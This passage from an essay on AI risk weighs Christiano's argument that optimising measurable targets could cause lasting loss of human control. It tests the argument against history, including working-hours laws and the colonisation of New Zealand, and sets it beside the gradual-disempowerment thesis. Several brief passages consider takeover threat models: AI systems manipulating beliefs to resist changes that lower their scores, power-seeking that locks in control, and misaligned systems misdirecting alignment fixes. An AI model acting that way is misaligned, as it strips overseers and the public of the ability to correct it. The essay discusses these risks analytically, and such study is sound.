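The word "lasting" rests on the fourth premise, since a society that can still correct its mistakes may eventually recover from the other three. Clarke gives five reasons why it might not:

- Anyone who gives up AI alone falls behind those who keep using it.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
- The published numbers look good, while critics can offer only a vague sense that something is wrong.
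- People depend on the systems and lose the skills to do without them, much as they would now struggle to give up electricity.
- The systems themselves oppose changes that would lower their scores, perhaps by manipulating what people believe.

Climate change illustrates the first three. Power companies that burned coal could undercut those that didn't, oil companies lobbied, and scientists took until the 1990s to reach a consensus on the cause. Farming illustrates dependence. It may have worsened the average person's health for thousands of years, but farmers outnumbered foragers and could push them off the land. After some generations, a farming community had too many people and too few skills to return to foraging.

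Clarke's closest analogy is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade with the British, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and trade at first made many Māori better off. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for what Clarke puts at about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once settlers were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

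This is a strong example of people losing control by steps that each seemed reasonable. It less clearly shows that the loss would be permanent. In 1998 the New Zealand government apologised to Ngāi Tahu, the tribe that had sold most of that land, and paid it NZ$170 million. The sum was a small fraction of the land's value, and it came 150 years late. Unlike a collection of shopping and news systems, the British also had an army and a plan for the land.

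That difference matters because opposition could stop a correction altogether, while the other four obstacles mainly make it slower or more expensive. Christiano seems to agree, since a commenter under his essay quotes a later remark in which he calls misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. But a target that omits rest doesn't by itself make a system resist being replaced. YouTube changed its main target from clicks to watch time in 2012, and nothing in the old recommender prevented it. The argument that the loss would be permanent therefore needs a further claim about AI systems that seek power, and that claim has little to do with measurement.

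Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, doubts that Christiano's slow decline could last. If people have reasonably well-aligned AI, he expects them to use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse much of the harm from products like click-maximising feeds. If they have lost the power to do that, he expects them to lose almost everything. Rohin Shah similarly thinks that AI may strengthen human reasoning enough to solve the problem by default. Another commenter answers that a system with slightly wrong aims may also aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to fix alignment. This reply is fair where nobody can check the proposed fix, but weaker for a feed, because researchers can run a trial to check whether people sleep better.

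It is also unclear whether millions of systems with simple goals would all push in one direction, and many of their effects might cancel out. But they wouldn't need to agree on anything to block a particular reform. Ten companies competing for people's time in the evening would each lose from a law that protected that time, so each would have a reason to oppose it.

### Working hours as a test

Clarke suggests looking for historical cases where the obstacles to correction did not produce a lasting loss. Working time is a good example. No mill owner's accounts recorded workers' rest, and the economic pressure against it was strong, but laws still guaranteed a minimum.

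The weekly day of rest is far older than the factory. Jewish law required it in antiquity, and in 321 the emperor Constantine ordered townspeople and judges to rest on Sundays, though farmers could go on working. No one had to show that the day's benefits outweighed the lost work, because religion required it. France removed this protection when it repealed its Sunday rest law in 1880, and it had no general right to a weekly day off until parliament restored one on secular grounds in 1906.

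Hours of work were harder to limit. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued in *Letters on the Factory Act* that a cotton mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so a shorter day would ruin the industry. Ten years later Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Some owners then kept their mills open much longer and moved these workers in and out in relays, which made it almost impossible for an inspector to work out how long anyone had worked. In 1850 a court ruled that this was legal. Parliament responded the same year by fixing the hours between which women and teenagers could work, normally six in the morning to six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. That allowed slightly more work than before, but an inspector could now enforce the limit by checking whether they were working outside those hours. The cotton industry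 kept growing through the 1850s.

Senior was wrong partly because rest helps people work. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, John Pencavel (2015) reanalysed records of British munitions workers in the First World War. Those who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56, so employers gained almost nothing from the 14 extra hours that workers could have spent resting.

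A count of free days doesn't measure whether people can spend them together, as a Soviet experiment showed. In 1929 the government introduced a continuous working week so that factories never had to close. Workers got every fifth day off instead of every seventh, but their days off were staggered, and many husbands, wives and friends no longer had a day together. People complained that a holiday alone was no holiday. From 1931 the government moved back towards a common day off, partly because machines that never stopped were wearing out. In 1940 it restored the seven-day week with Sunday as the day of rest.

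These reforms had several things in their favour, and not all of them carry over to AI:

| What helped | Working time | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A simple measure could stand in for rest | The clock and the calendar | Partly, since phones count minutes and notifications |
| One party controlled the time | The employer | No, because many companies share one evening |
| Competitors faced the same rule | Within each country | Possible for consumer products, much harder for rival armies |
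| People could feel the loss | Exhaustion and injuries | Less, if the change is slow |
| Reformers had leverage or allies | Strikes, clergy, landowners and some mill owners | Users can leave, but workers may lose leverage |
| Officials could keep up with evasion | Yes, after a few years | Uncertain, if software finds loopholes faster than people can close them |

About half of these conditions hold at least partly for today's consumer products, which is a reason to expect that some floors are achievable. Most would fail in the world Christiano describes. He imagines regulators facing systems they can't understand, whereas the mill owners who invented relays were no cleverer than the officials who stopped them.

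Working time also shows how slow a successful correction can be. Campaigners in Britain had been demanding a ten-hour day since the early 1830s, but an international convention did not set a standard of eight hours a day and 48 a week until 1919. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a ten-hour limit for bakers in 1905, and Congress did not pass a general law on working hours until 1938. These limits came too late to restore the rest lost by children who entered the mills in 1833, though their great-grandchildren benefited.

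### When institutions no longer need people

A different explanation for why people got weekends and schools is that the powerful needed those people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their argument doesn't depend on anything being hard to measure.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies mostly make what people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to provide education and extend political rights. Even a harmful ideology has to leave enough followers alive to spread it.

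If AI can do the work, these reasons weaken. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws that might restrain them. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or a coordinated bid for power, and even if each AI system were aligned with its designers' intentions.

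They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and culture. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities such as food and land because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

This fills the largest gap in Christiano's argument. Correction could fail even if no system resists it, because people would lack the leverage that earlier reformers had. As before, though, the threat is more to independence, meaning the ability to refuse, than to free time, at least while somebody supports the people whose work nobody needs.

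History only partly fits the theory. Women and teenagers got the ten-hour day first, even though they couldn't vote and had little bargaining power of their own, but mill owners did need their labour. Rich democracies also pay generous pensions to people who have stopped working. Pensioners can vote, however, and it is unclear whether votes would still influence the state if it needed nobody's work.

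Oil-rich countries offer a rough test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue without taxing their citizens much. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such general effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and has remained one. If Norway is typical, a country that has strong institutions before its workers lose their leverage may be able to keep those institutions.

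The economist Tyler Cowen replied to the paper on his blog in 2025. He expected many competing AI systems, with checks and balances between them and plenty of human ownership, and he saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. The collusion point doesn't rebut the paper, since Kulveit and colleagues explicitly don't rely on collusion. Ownership is a better objection, because ordinary people who own shares in AI systems would keep an income and some control. But ownership would have to be widespread, and owners would have to remain willing to overrule a system even when doing so reduces its earnings.

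Critics also complain that these stories never spell out the steps from capable AI to lost control. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, reread the examples of influence-seeking systems in Christiano's essay and found them too vague for him to know what to expect. The same complaint applies to *Gradual Disempowerment*. In many possible futures, AI handles complexity and coordination better than people do, and everyone benefits. AI could also forecast the results of a careless instruction before anyone carried it out.

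The figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite could be used as one way to test their claim. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 30%, and nothing replaced it, people would be losing the economic leverage the argument is about. If the share stayed where it has been for a century while AI took over a large part of the work, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Waiting for this evidence is risky, however, because by the time the share has halved, people may already find it harder to act.

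### Three outcomes

People who say that unmeasured goods will be "lost" may have quite different outcomes in mind:

| Outcome | What it requires | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| A worse life that people could still change | Systems with partial targets that compete with goods people care about | Machines that steer society, or any failure of correction |
| A loss that people no longer notice | The same, plus adaptation or the disappearance of anything to compare with | Systems that resist change |
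| A loss that people can't reverse | Systems that steer much of society, goods without a floor and a failure of correction | Ignorance of the loss |

The first needs only a weak version of the premises. Victorian mills produced it with no machine learning at all.

A slow loss is much easier to miss. People who grow up with a feed in every spare minute have no earlier life to compare with it, and their own reports will help little if their wishes have adjusted. But such a loss may be easy to reverse once someone points it out. An experiment like the fortnight without mobile internet can give people that comparison, as long as researchers keep running such experiments and some people still know how to live without a constant feed.

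A loss can also be permanent when people can see it. People know a great deal about climate change and still can't bring back a melted glacier. Nothing physical would prevent people from recovering rest and independence, since an hour on the stoop is still possible after fifty years of neglect. Those losses would be permanent only if people had become dependent, if systems were too hard to change, or if people had lost the leverage to insist on change.

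Christiano's argument for an irreversible outcome needs all four premises to be true. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. Kulveit and colleagues describe a partly separate route to that outcome, which would raise its overall probability somewhat. On their account, people could lose their leverage even if machine learning were as good at pursuing goals that nobody can measure as it is at pursuing measurable ones.
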